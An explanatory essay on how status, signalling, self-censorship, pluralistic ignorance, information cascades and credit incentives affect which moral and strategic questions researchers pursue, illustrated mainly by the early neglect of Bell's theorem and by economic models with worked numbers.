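# How prestige and signalling shape which moral and strategic questions are taken seriously

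## What does it mean to say that status decides which questions are taken seriously?

Researchers, funders and governments can attend to only a few of the questions open to them. They choose partly by importance, but they also take up questions that bring them respect or show loyalty to a group, and avoid questions that might make them look foolish or disloyal. The effect could be especially large for moral and strategic questions, such as which beings deserve concern or how dangerous advanced AI may become, because there is often no early result to show that a choice was bad. A case from physics, where results did eventually come in, illustrates the effect more clearly.

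Quantum mechanics predicts only the probability of each measurement result. Einstein and a few others suspected that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that determine each result in advance. By the 1950s most physicists thought the matter was closed. John von Neumann had published a proof that hidden variables were impossible, and the common view was that Niels Bohr had answered Einstein. Then John Bell, a particle theorist at CERN in Geneva, made part of the question testable. He considered local theories, in which measuring one particle cannot affect another far away, and showed that any local hidden-variable theory must disagree with quantum mechanics in certain experiments.

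Bell's paper appeared in 1965, and physicists mostly ignored it. *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* (Freire, 2006) found only three papers that cited it before John Clauser and his co-authors took it up in 1969. One was by Bell himself, and the other two missed the point. *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* (Freire, 2022) reports that Léon Rosenfeld, a defender of Bohr's views, wrote to Bell in 1966 that this line of work was a waste of his talent. When Clauser went to Richard Feynman to discuss an experiment, Feynman told him to come back once he had found an error in the theory's predictions. Clauser and Stuart Freedman ran the first test anyway, at Berkeley in 1972, and Clauser never got the academic post he wanted. When Alain Aspect brought Bell a plan for a better experiment a few years later, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent job, which he did. Aspect's results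 of 1981 and 1982 made the subject respectable, and he, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize for such work.

### Status, prestige and dominance

Status is a person's or group's standing in the eyes of others. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, separated two ways of getting it, dominance and prestige. Dominance rests on fear, and *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, defines it as arising from aggression, threats and intimidation. People give prestige freely to others for their skill, knowledge or virtue. A head of department who can end a career has dominance, a mathematician whom colleagues admire for her theorems has prestige, and many senior people have some of each.

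Henrich and Gil-White explain prestige through learning. Copying a skilled hunter is useful, but skill is hard to observe, since the catch of large game depends partly on luck. Learners therefore look at whom other people watch, copy and defer to. They defer to that person in exchange for access, which adds to the cues that the next learner sees. They also can't tell which of the hunter's habits produce the success, so they copy widely. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, give the example of a learner who might pick up a magic charm along with the useful techniques. The same reasoning would explain why people listen to the admired on subjects outside their expertise. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) caution that prestige bias, as the tendency is called, means learning from whoever receives attention and freely given deference, whatever that person's formal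 rank.

If this account is right, attention can concentrate on certain questions without anyone being cynical. A student who cannot yet judge which problems matter looks at what admired researchers work on. Those researchers may have chosen well, or they may have chosen the same way when they were students.

The evidence for prestige bias is mixed. In an experiment by Atkisson and colleagues, which Jiménez and Mesoudi review, participants designed virtual arrowheads and could copy other players' designs. They copied a design more often when they saw that others had looked at it for a long time. In the last round they could also see each design's score, but they still relied on attention about as much as on scores, although attention was unrelated to success in this experiment. This may have been a habit from the earlier rounds. Ethnographic records contain little evidence that people prefer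 to copy the prestigious, though earlier anthropologists may not have looked for it. Chellappoo (2021) examined two studies that others cite as evidence for prestige bias and argued that neither clearly favours it over an account in which people act as goal-directed agents.

Prestige can also lag behind usefulness. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, good hunters still earned respect, but schooling and fluent Spanish, not hunting skill, predicted who had influence when a village settled a dispute.

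Zeng and colleagues report growing evidence that dominance and prestige are separate. The economist Robin Hanson challenges this distinction in *Prestige As Mob-Enforced Dominance*, whose title indicates that a crowd may enforce deference that looks voluntary. A junior researcher who follows a widely admired figure's view of what is worth studying may therefore do so out of admiration or out of fear of the figure's other admirers.

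### How a choice becomes a signal

A signal is an act or statement from which others infer a trait they cannot see, such as ability, loyalty or kindness. The standard model comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), in which an employer cannot observe applicants' ability before hiring them. Suppose a credential raises pay by 4, and acquiring it costs able people 2 in time, money and effort but costs everyone else 6. Able applicants gain 2 by acquiring it, while less able applicants would lose 2. Only the able acquire it, so the employer's belief that holders are able is correct, even if they learned nothing from the course. Any raise between 2 and 6 has the same effect. If the credential cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer could infer nothing from it.

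Spence's own example shows how signalling can be wasteful. Half the applicants produce 1 and half produce 2, and a unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group ½. Without signalling, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. Suppose he instead pays 2 to anyone with at least *t* units of education and 1 to the rest. The less able stay out if 2 − *t* < 1, and the able enrol if 2 − *t*/2 > 1, so any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the groups perfectly. At a threshold of 1.2, the able keep 1.4 after paying for education and the others get 1, both less than the original 1.5. Raising the threshold to 1.8 reduces what the able keep to 1.1 without improving the sorting.

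An outcome can also be stable when everyone acquires the signal and nobody learns anything from it. If the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units is less able, everyone acquires 0.4 units and earns the average of 1.5, because even a less able applicant keeps 1.1 that way, compared with 1 for refusing.

Applicants in Spence's model study because it pays, and they need not think of themselves as signalling. Similarly, a researcher may avoid a disreputable question only because she has noticed that such projects go badly for people. The reward may be a salary or, among academics, credit for a result. The model also allows a false belief to survive for lack of evidence. If nobody acquires a certain level of education, the employer never finds out what people with that education can do. Bell warned Aspect that most physicists considered the subject fit for crackpots. If able people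 stay away for that reason, the field will consist of people with secure jobs or little reputation to lose, and onlookers will see few reasons to change their minds. Some onlookers may privately find the question interesting but wrongly suppose that hardly anyone else does, which is called pluralistic ignorance.

People signal other traits besides ability. Speaking up for a group's favoured question may be easy for a believer and much harder for a doubter. If so, doing it can signal that the speaker belongs to the group, whether or not the question is important.

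### Questions, answers and speakers

Status can affect which question people ask, which answer they believe and whom they hear. The three come apart in the Bell case.

At Harvard, Richard Holt and Francis Pipkin obtained a result that contradicted quantum mechanics. They distrusted it, largely because the theory had succeeded everywhere else, and never published it. Clauser repeated their experiment and his results agreed with quantum mechanics, as did those of Edward Fry and Randall Thompson in Texas. The physicists who expected quantum mechanics to hold were right about the answer, but the view that the question did not deserve an experiment looks mistaken by the field's later judgement.

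Whether a proposal is taken seriously can depend on who speaks for it. Clauser needed Eugene Commins's apparatus and student for his experiment at Berkeley, but Commins dismissed the proposal as worthless. The experiment went ahead because Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate, pressed Commins to cooperate. According to *The Laureates of the Nobel Prize in Physics 2022. Some personal memories* (2023), Townes also gave Clauser his job, half of it for the experiment and half for radio astronomy.

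The claim that status decides what people take seriously is mainly about which questions they consider. It can be true even when the prevailing answer is correct, and proving that people trust eminent speakers too much would not establish it.

To take a question seriously is to give it money, jobs, publication, time on an agenda or a reasoned reply. All of these leave traces:

- Money: Fry's first grant application failed. By his account the reviewers did not argue about the physics and wrote that the National Science Foundation should not spend money on fruitless pursuits.
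- Jobs: the head of a department at San Jose wrote to ask whether Clauser's work was "real physics".
- Publication: by 2005 Bell's paper had more than 2,000 citations, of which 144 dated from before the end of 1982.
- Agenda time: at a Cambridge meeting in 1969 on alternatives to quantum theory, none of the participants cited Bell. In 1976 he and Bernard d'Espagnat could fill a meeting in Sicily with 36 people working on the subject.
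- Reasoned reply: Feynman gave Clauser none, although Fry remembered a friendly reception from him in 1974.

These records need careful reading. Freire points out that citation counts are hard to compare across fields of different size. Participants also disagree. The writer David Wick asked several whether the work had hurt their standing, funding or job prospects, and each said no. Holt remembered little interest at Harvard but no stigma. Freire's less positive account draws partly on letters from the period, including the one that mentions the San Jose inquiry, and those letters deserve more weight than recollections. Clauser's statement that his former adviser called such experiments junk science is also a recollection.

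### Too little attention compared with what?

None of these measures shows distortion, the gap between the attention a question gets and the attention it would merit. For that one needs a baseline. Effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, commonly use importance, tractability and neglect. The value of adding one researcher is then roughly a product:

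value of a full answer × share of the answer gained per 1% more effort × percentage that one researcher adds to the effort

One more physicist increases the number of people working on a question by 25% if there are already four, and by 0.25% if there are 400. If the other two terms are equal, the extra physicist is worth a hundred times as much on the neglected question.

The other two terms are seldom equal, and people dispute them. Commins held that thousands of experiments had already proved what Clauser wanted to test, which puts the first term near zero. Fry hoped for a breakthrough in understanding the quantum world. Both were competent to judge and knew much the same physics. The question's neglect does not show which of them was right, because worthless questions are neglected too. The people best placed to estimate importance also learned what counts as important from the field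 whose priorities are in doubt.

Hindsight is a limited guide to whether a field was wrong to dismiss a question. Quantum computing and cryptography now rest on the effect that Bell's theorem brought to light, but they became fields only in the 1990s, so nobody in 1970 could have counted them as reasons to study the theorem. Freire warns that calling Holt and Pipkin's loss of interest a failure risks anachronism. Such examples are also a biased sample, because dismissed questions that later led to a Nobel Prize are easier to find than those that deserved dismissal. A collection of vindicated outsiders therefore cannot show how often a field dismisses questions wrongly.

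We can partly get around this problem by looking at how the same question is treated when its standing changes. After his rejection, Fry applied to another funder, Research Corporation, with a strong letter from the Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner, and presented the Bell test as one of several uses for a general technique. The experiment went ahead. This is consistent with a status effect, but experiments at Berkeley and Harvard had meanwhile produced conflicting results, which also made another test more useful.

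### Explanations that do not need status

Five other explanations can account for a neglected question, and anyone who blames status has to exclude them.

The evidence may have been weak at the time. Von Neumann's proof gave physicists a respectable reason to ignore hidden variables. That reason weakened considerably in 1952, when David Bohm constructed a working hidden-variable theory, and further in 1966, when Bell identified an assumption in the proof that rival theories did not need to satisfy.

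Physicists may have neglected the question because they had no way to make progress on it. Bohm's theory gave the same predictions as the standard one, so no experiment could distinguish them, and Albert Messiah, in his influential textbook, assigned the controversy to the philosophy of science for that reason. This probably explains much of the neglect before Bell's paper, but it explains much less after 1969, when Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Holt published a workable design for the experiment.

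People may honestly disagree about what a result would be worth. Clauser recalled colleagues at Berkeley asking what the point had been, since he got exactly the result anyone would have expected. Someone with no interest in reputation could raise the same objection. Asking whether the work is physics at all is different, because it concerns how the question is labelled rather than what an answer would add.

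A shortage of money may have contributed to Clauser's rejections. American public funding for physics shrank in the early 1970s, when he was looking for a post, and the historian Daniel Kevles compared the resulting shortage of jobs to the depression of the 1930s. Freire claims that prejudice against the subject influenced some of the people who decided, but does not claim to know why each department turned Clauser down.

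Finally, researchers may set a question aside because they sensibly specialise in other work. Pipkin's 1972 grant proposal listed completing Holt's experiment sixth among seven goals. He was building a programme of precision measurements on atoms, where he had the equipment and a strong reputation, and the Bell test was a small extension of that programme. A physicist in that position can let an interesting question go because other work is a better use of his time, and to outsiders this looks the same as avoiding embarrassment.

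## Why would sincere people stay silent about a question they think important?

A researcher may think a question is important and still avoid raising it because the people best known for raising it have a bad reputation. Her colleagues can't see her reasons for bringing it up, so they may assume she is like the people who usually do. This guilt by association can silence a field even if everyone in it reasons well.

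### Loury's argument

In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, the economist Loury (1994) described public debate as a game in which listeners try to work out a speaker's real commitments and speakers edit their words accordingly. His central argument assumes that a community shuns anyone who says certain things, and that the people who most fully share its values are mostly also the ones who most want to stay in good standing there. Sincere members therefore have more to lose by speaking, so a person who says those things anyway is more likely than average not to share the values. Listeners are right to infer this. But sincere members foresee the inference and keep quiet, which leaves the subject to people who don't share the community's values.

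Loury applies this to the American campaign in the 1980s to get universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. He supposes that some liberal university presidents doubted that selling would help black South Africans, but that those who cared most about racism also most dreaded the students' disapproval, so they gave in early. Open opposition then increasingly came from people with no record of caring about racism, which made it even harder for a liberal doubter to speak. Loury objects that universities decided without studying the consequences, though he doesn't claim that selling the shares was a mistake. He offers his account as plausible and has no data on what presidents privately thought. He also names three prominent opponents of selling who had solid liberal reputations.

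A speaker can't dispel doubts about her motives by declaring that they are good. People with bad motives can say the same thing just as easily, so listeners learn nothing from it, as employers in Spence's model learn nothing from a credential that everyone can earn with equal ease. Loury thinks the declaration can even backfire, because someone who opens with "some of my best friends are..." shows that she knows how her next remark will sound and intends to make it anyway.

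The same pressure can affect which questions researchers ask. In 1976, by Loury's account, the president and several prominent members of the American Sociological Association tried to have James Coleman censured for reporting that busing pupils across cities to desegregate schools led white families to leave. Others who see such a reaction may decide not to investigate. Colleagues may also examine unwelcome results more severely than welcome ones, which biases the published evidence towards what the community hoped to find. Loury, in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, adds that apparent consensus can then stop being evidence of what people think.

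### A field with two stable outcomes

Suppose a field has 100 experts, ten of whom are cranks who always raise a certain question. Of the other 90, 27 privately think the question is important. Listeners can't tell a crank from a serious expert who raises the same question, so they judge each speaker by the share of cranks among everyone who raises it. If all 27 speak, 10 of the 37 speakers are cranks.

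Suppose a serious expert gains 1 from speaking but loses 3 if listeners are certain she is a crank. If they instead think she is a crank with probability *p*, her net gain is 1 − 3*p*, so she is better off speaking only when *p* is below one third.

| Share of the 27 who speak | Probability that a speaker is a crank | Gain from speaking |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27% | 0.19 |
| Half | 43% | −0.28 |
| A tenth | 79% | −1.36 |
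| None | 100% | −2 |

If all 27 speak, none of them has a reason to stop, but if none speaks, the first to try would lose 2. The same people with the same opinions can therefore end up all speaking or all silent. The tipping point is 20 serious speakers, when cranks make up 10 of the 30 people speaking. With 21 serious speakers, speaking is worthwhile and the rest have reason to join, but with 19 it isn't, and people start to drop out.

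In this example, silence is more stable than general speech. If the field had 14 cranks, general speech would collapse even with every concerned expert taking part, because any given speaker would have a 35% chance of being a crank. Having fewer cranks would make silence easier to break but wouldn't rule it out, since a lone serious speaker would still look like a crank. With only one crank in the field, three serious speakers acting together would be enough to break the silence.

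An expert whose standing nobody questions can speak when others can't. Loury calls this protection "natural cover" and gives the example of American policy towards communist China. By his account, the Senate rejected Philip Jessup for a diplomatic post in the 1950s because he had once attended a conference on whether to reconsider the policy. Two decades later, Richard Nixon, who was such a firm anti-communist that nobody could suspect him of sympathy with Beijing, changed the policy.

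It is less obvious why such a person's speech should protect anyone else. Careful listeners might conclude that she is no crank and go on suspecting the other speakers exactly as before. Two eminent speakers also do little to a head count, since 10 of 12 speakers would still be cranks. They can move the field in other ways:

- People may judge a subject by whichever speakers come to mind. If each eminent speaker weighs as much as 11 ordinary ones in that impression, the apparent share of cranks falls to 10 in 32, or 31%, and speaking pays for everybody.
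- Everyone hears the eminent speakers, and everyone knows that the others heard them too. If each concerned expert now expects most of the others to speak, it pays her to speak, and the expectation comes true.
- Their company may make the suspicion less damaging. If a reputation as a crank cost 2 instead of 3, the tipping point would fall from 20 serious speakers to 10.

The endorsements that concern about advanced AI received from well-known people between 2014 and 2026 are a possible case.

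But standing does not always protect the speaker. Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, had opposed Nazism and supported Israel throughout his career. In a 1988 speech commemorating the anti-Jewish pogrom of November 1938, he bluntly described how attractive Hitler's successes had looked to ordinary Germans. Nobody accused him of anti-Semitism, but the outcry forced him to resign. Loury concedes that the case doesn't quite fit his theory. He suggests that some listeners knew Jenninger was not a Nazi sympathiser but wanted him punished anyway, because real sympathisers would otherwise feel free to talk the same way. A group that reasons like this has a motive to silence the speakers who could change the field.

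### An honest adviser who wants to be heard later

The experts in the example value their reputations for their own sake. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that an adviser who cares only about good decisions may also hide what she believes.

In his model, an official must decide how far to adopt a policy that is equally likely to be good or bad. An adviser has judged which it is, and she is right with probability γ, between one half and 1. With probability λ she is honest and wants what the official wants. Otherwise she is biased and always wants more of the policy. She recommends for or against, and the official acts and then learns whether the policy was good. He then revises his opinion of her and asks her advice on a second matter.

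Because a biased adviser recommends the policy more often, recommending it counts against an adviser, even when she turns out to be right. Take λ = ½ and γ = ¾, and let the biased adviser always say yes. If the policy is in fact good, an honest adviser says yes three times in four and a biased one every time. After a correct yes, the probability that she is honest is

(½ × ¾) / (½ × ¾ + ½ × 1) = 3/7, or 43%.

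The probability that the adviser is honest was 50% before she spoke. A mistaken yes lowers it to 20%. Even a mistaken no raises it to 100%, because in this case only honest advisers ever say no.

An honest adviser therefore has a reason to say no when she believes the answer is yes. She cares about her reputation only because she wants the official to listen to her on later questions. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough compared with the present one, the official learns nothing from her first recommendation, because he knows she would say no whatever she believed. Morris gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she would recommend it anyway to protect her reputation, people learn nothing from her recommendation even when she sincerely supports the policy.

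This result explains only some silence. Information is lost when the present question is unimportant relative to later ones, but an expert who thinks it matters more than anything she will be asked later should speak, even though doing so will reduce her influence. The model best fits someone who thinks a question is important, but not important enough to risk her influence over later ones.

The result also depends on the bias running in one known direction. If biased advisers were equally common on both sides, advisers could still give honest advice in this two-answer version. They could also do so if they could prove afterwards what they had seen, and a dislike of lying would make honest advice more likely. The problem should therefore be worst where the disreputable advocates all lean the same way and the evidence is expert judgement that nobody can check. Many moral and strategic questions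 are closer to this case than the Bell experiments were.

It might not help either if listeners stopped judging speakers. Morris points out that scrutiny restrains biased advisers and helps the official identify them. These benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on the numbers. In the field of 100 experts, when only a tenth of the concerned experts talk, listeners who suspect a speaker are right 79% of the time.

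### Preference falsification

Fear of guilt by association is one reason for what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines this as conveying to others a preference that differs from the one a person would express without social pressure. An expert can do this by belittling a question she privately takes seriously, or by letting colleagues mistake her silence for lack of interest.

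Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) uses the idea to explain why some major revolutions took everyone by surprise. People who have come to dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly stronger can then bring down the government's support. This explanation relies on people having different thresholds. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* defines a person's threshold as the smallest number of visible dissidents that would lead that person to join them.

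Suppose ten researchers would all like to discuss a forbidden question. The first will speak once one other person has, the second once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for ten. Nobody speaks until a visiting professor raises the question at a seminar. The first researcher then joins in, which is enough for the second, and soon all ten are talking. But if the first researcher had been slightly more timid and waited for two others, the visitor would have spoken alone. The ten hold the same opinions in both cases, so nobody could predict the outcome from those opinions without also knowing how many others each researcher was waiting for.

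Falsification may not last. Living Economics notes that private opinion eventually moves away from ideas people can't voice, because those who never hear an idea may never consider it. Students who join a department where nobody voices a concern might never develop it themselves.

### Pluralistic ignorance

In Kuran's account people may know perfectly well that others agree with them. In pluralistic ignorance they wrongly believe that few do.

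In classic research published in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller surveyed Princeton students about drinking on campus. According to Schroeder and Prentice's *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (1998), students from all four years rated themselves less comfortable with campus drinking than both the average student and their friends. They also overestimated how uniformly other students supported drinking. In one of the studies, men's attitudes shifted over time towards the norm they had wrongly perceived, while women's did not.

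An earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, which Schroeder and Prentice also report, shows how large the error can be. Students chose among five statements about drinking. Nearly two thirds said their own view was that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% chose one of them as the general attitude on campus.

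Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* attributes the mistake to heavy drinking being much easier to see than disapproval, which students are reluctant to show. Researchers might make a similar mistake, because they can see which projects their colleagues pursue but not which ones those colleagues would have liked to pursue.

To measure pluralistic ignorance, researchers compare the average of people's own attitudes with their average estimate of the group's attitude. Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance* notes that this requires a representative sample of the group. A survey answered mostly by worried people would make the group look more worried than it is. The comparison also requires honest answers. Students who understated their own comfort with drinking to seem responsible would create a gap between the two averages even if they judged their peers correctly.

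### Information cascades

People can also begin to neglect a question without anyone hiding a view. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which people sensibly set aside their own evidence because of what they have seen others do.

Suppose a question is as likely to be important as not, and each researcher who examines it has a two-in-three chance of judging its importance correctly. Researchers decide in turn whether to work on it. Each sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them, and follows her own finding if the evidence is evenly balanced overall. The first two researchers therefore act on what they found. If both decline, the third can infer that both found the question unimportant. Even if she found it important, the findings are two to one against, so she should put the probability that it is important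 at one third and decline. Since she would decline whatever she found, the fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after him, so they all decline too.

With these numbers, the first two researchers are both right in four cases out of nine and both wrong in one. If they disagree, the process in effect starts again. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however large it grows, whereas a hundred researchers who pooled their evidence would almost never get it wrong. One solid public result can reverse a wrong cascade, because the refusals of a hundred people may rest on only two findings.

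### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in what a silent person believes:

| | Her view of the question | Her view of her colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preference falsification | Important | May or may not know that many agree |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Important | Wrongly thinks that few agree |
| Information cascade | Probably unimportant, judging by others' choices | Thinks that they found it unimportant |

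A survey can separate some of these explanations. If people call a question important in anonymous answers and unimportant in signed ones, they are falsifying their views. If their anonymous answers show more concern than they attribute to their colleagues, that points to pluralistic ignorance. A cascade should produce neither gap, but it should leave traces in the field's history. People who examined the question before they knew what others had chosen should disagree more than those who came later, and latecomers should give other people's choices as their reason.

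Publishing the survey would be a further test, because pluralistic ignorance should weaken once people learn the true figures. Schroeder and Prentice had first-year students at Princeton discuss either how students misjudge each other's views on drinking or how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking significantly less, which suggests that the misperception had affected behaviour, although the study relied on students' own reports of their drinking. Guilt by association could persist even after the figures were published. All 100 experts in the example might know that 27 of them privately think the question important, and a lone speaker would still look like a crank.

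In practice, these causes combine. Some people hide their views because they fear a bad reputation, others then underestimate how common those views are, and newcomers take the silence as evidence that there is nothing to discuss.

The models show that silence can be stable, but not that any particular silence hides concern. Suppose only 2 of the 90 serious experts thought the question important. Speaking would never be worthwhile for them, since 10 of the 12 speakers would be cranks even if both spoke up. An outsider would hear only the ten cranks, just as when 27 people are keeping quiet. Someone whose favourite question attracts no interest can always claim that colleagues are secretly interested, and Loury himself says that some complaints about political correctness are really laments that the complainer's views are unpopular. Telling these cases apart requires finding out what people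 think when they can speak without penalty, which is why private surveys of AI researchers matter to the dispute over AI risk.

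## Do researchers choose questions for the credit they bring?

Too few researchers may work on a question, even if nobody is afraid to raise it, because another question offers greater rewards. Part of the reward is credit, the recognition researchers get for a result through citations, jobs, prizes and reputation.

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that eminent scientists get more than their share of credit, while little-known scientists get less for work that is just as good. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) write in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* that productivity and fame make it easier to be productive and famous later.

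The effect Merton described in people can also extend to the questions they study. If journals, funders and readers give more attention to whatever a famous researcher works on, a beginner may get more credit for joining that work than for equally good work on a subject nobody follows.

### Two questions with unequal credit

Suppose a hundred researchers choose between two questions that are equally important and equally easy to solve. The first carries 10 units of credit and the second carries 2, and the people working on each question share its credit equally. If everyone chose the first, each would get 0.1 units, and the first person to switch to the second would get 2. People therefore switch until about 83 work on the first question and 17 on the second, when everyone gets about 0.12. If credit matched importance, they would split evenly.

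Researchers could make the choice in this example without being vain, if they found both questions equally fascinating and used credit only to break the tie. The loss is still large, because so few people work on the second question that one more would do about five times as much good there as on the first.

Competition also limits the damage, since 17 people work on the unfashionable question even though it carries a fifth of the credit. The philosopher Philip Kitcher similarly argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can divide itself among rival methods better if its members want credit than if they care only about the truth.

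An example with invented numbers shows how. A hundred researchers want to answer one question. Method A has a 60% chance of being the right approach, method B has a 30% chance, and otherwise neither works. If *n* people use the right method, they find the answer with probability *n*/(*n* + 10), so the first few recruits matter much more than the last few. Researchers who simply follow the method most likely to be right will all choose A, and the community succeeds with probability 0.6 × 100/110, or 55%. Now suppose that the people using the successful method share a prize. They settle at 70 on A and 30 on B, where everyone has the same prospects, and the probability of success becomes

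0.6 × 70/80 + 0.3 × 30/40 = 75%.

The best possible division, about 60 and 40, is less than half a percentage point better.

The truth-seekers do badly here because each of them asks which method is most likely to be right. If they asked where they could add most, some would leave the more popular method for B even without a prize. Kitcher also takes the prize as given. Competition can spread researchers sensibly across the ways of winning a prize, but it doesn't correct a prize that is too large for the question.

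Michael Strevens defended a harsher way of awarding credit, the priority rule, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under this rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets all the credit, however close the others were. Strevens argued that a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, and that crediting only the first can lead researchers to divide their efforts in a way that serves society well. The rule works only if people can recognise a discovery when someone makes one. They could in the Bell experiments, but research on moral questions rarely produces a discovery they can recognise.

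In both arguments, researchers working on the same question compete for credit. But citations come largely from people working on the same question, so having more colleagues there can also bring a researcher more credit. If each researcher's credit grew with the number of colleagues on her question, nobody would gain by switching to the less popular one. All hundred researchers could then end up on either question, depending on which one the first few chose.

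### Does a risky question pay?

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tried to measure what biomedical researchers choose to study and how they are rewarded for it. They used 6.5 million abstracts and treated two chemicals as linked if they appeared in the same abstract. A paper could repeat a known link, link two known chemicals for the first time, or introduce a chemical new to the literature, which they called a jump.

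Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links were repeats, 12.4% were new and 1.8% were jumps. These proportions hardly changed over the period, even though the ratio of possible new links to known ones rose from 22:1 to 188:1. We can't infer from these ratios how many of the untried links were worth testing, since most pairs of chemicals may have no interesting relationship.

Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average in their first three years, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a jump. Suppose a project that repeats known links has an 80% chance of ending in a paper. A new-link project would then need a 61% chance to bring the same expected number of citations, and a jump project would need a 52% chance. Foster and colleagues think the real chances are probably lower, in which case a researcher who wants citations should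 stick to known links. They couldn't check this, because failed projects don't produce papers to count.

Foster and colleagues conclude that researchers sometimes take this risk in the hope of a major success. They looked at 241,176 papers by the winners of 137 prizes in biology, medicine and chemistry. Jumps, and new links between chemicals from the same area of research, were more common in these papers than in the literature as a whole. Curiosity would produce the same pattern, though, and they concede that the winners may just have been luckier. The data also contain false links, since an abstract can mention two chemicals without relating them.

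UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* gives the example of a young researcher who has to publish often and so prefers incremental experiments, which journals are more likely to accept. Bell had a similar worry when he asked Aspect whether he had a permanent job. But *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found no strong association between a paper's novelty and what reviewers recommended. Reviewers for physics journals somewhat preferred papers that combined unusual elements with familiar ones. If something discourages unusual questions in these fields, it probably acts before submission, for instance when people apply for grants or decide which experiments are likely to work.

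Researchers who switch to a question they think matters more can also expect to lose credit. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues examined millions of papers and patents. They found that work has less impact the further its authors have moved from their earlier work, and that this penalty has grown over the past five decades. Researchers who switch may also be less good at the new subject. To that extent, staying with a familiar subject is sensible specialisation, as it may have been for Pipkin at Harvard.

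### When a leading scientist dies

It is hard to tell from publication records whether people avoid a subject because of who works on it, since leading scientists and promising subjects tend to go together. Azoulay and his co-authors got around this problem by studying what happened when a leading scientist died.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Half were 61 or younger when they died. The study compared the 3,076 small subfields in which they had been publishing with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientist was still alive. An algorithm defined the subfields by comparing the words and index terms of papers, so a paper could belong to a subfield even if its authors had never met or cited the eminent scientist.

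After a star's death, the output of their former co-authors fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while non-collaborators' output rose by 8.6%. Within five years the increase had made up for the loss. Grants followed a similar pattern. Most of the new work came from people outside the subfield, who took up its central topics but drew on different literature. Their contributions were often important, at least judging by citations. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%.

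Outsiders had apparently been staying away while the star was alive. Azoulay and his co-authors found little sign that the stars had blocked them directly, since fewer than one in a hundred sat on a grant review panel at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder. They suggest that the prospect of challenging a star was enough to deter outsiders. Consistent with this, the increase was about 13% in the subfields of the more cited stars and 4% in those of the less cited. It also seemed smaller where the star's co-authors sat on funding panels or wrote many editorials, but these differences are uncertain.

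The example of the hundred researchers suggests an explanation that doesn't require fear or deference. When a star's team publishes less, fewer people share the credit for its questions, and others move in until the shares are equal again. This would explain why the newcomers replaced the lost papers almost exactly, and why their total output didn't rise, since they gave up other work to move. It explains less well why the growth came mostly from papers that did not cite the star. That pattern suggests that people with a different approach had been holding back, although outsiders might cite different work even if they hadn't been holding back.

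On either explanation, scientists chose different subjects because one person was gone, not because the subjects had become more important. But the newcomers mostly pursued the subfield's existing questions by new means, so the study is better evidence about who enters a field than about which questions the field neglects. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to subjects with very different ways of working, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

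### Questions that arrive with a new colleague

A department can take up a question by hiring someone who already works on it, without any of its current members changing their minds. Morgan and colleagues followed five topics through the 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. They counted a department as having adopted a topic once a member had published on it. Of the 241 adoptions, 88 (37%) came with a new hire who had already worked on the topic.

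Some of these would have occurred by chance, so Morgan and colleagues reassigned paper titles at random and counted again.

| Topic | Share of adoptions that came through hiring | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modelling | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

The difference was statistically significant for every topic except deep learning, which may have been so popular that existing staff took it up without a new colleague introducing it.

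When universities adopted a topic through hiring, it came from a more prestigious university in 81% of cases. This mostly reflects academic hiring in general, because only about one computer scientist in eight gets a post at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them. Eighteen departments had trained half of all the staff. The interests of a few departments can therefore spread to the rest even if nobody chooses a topic for the credit it brings.

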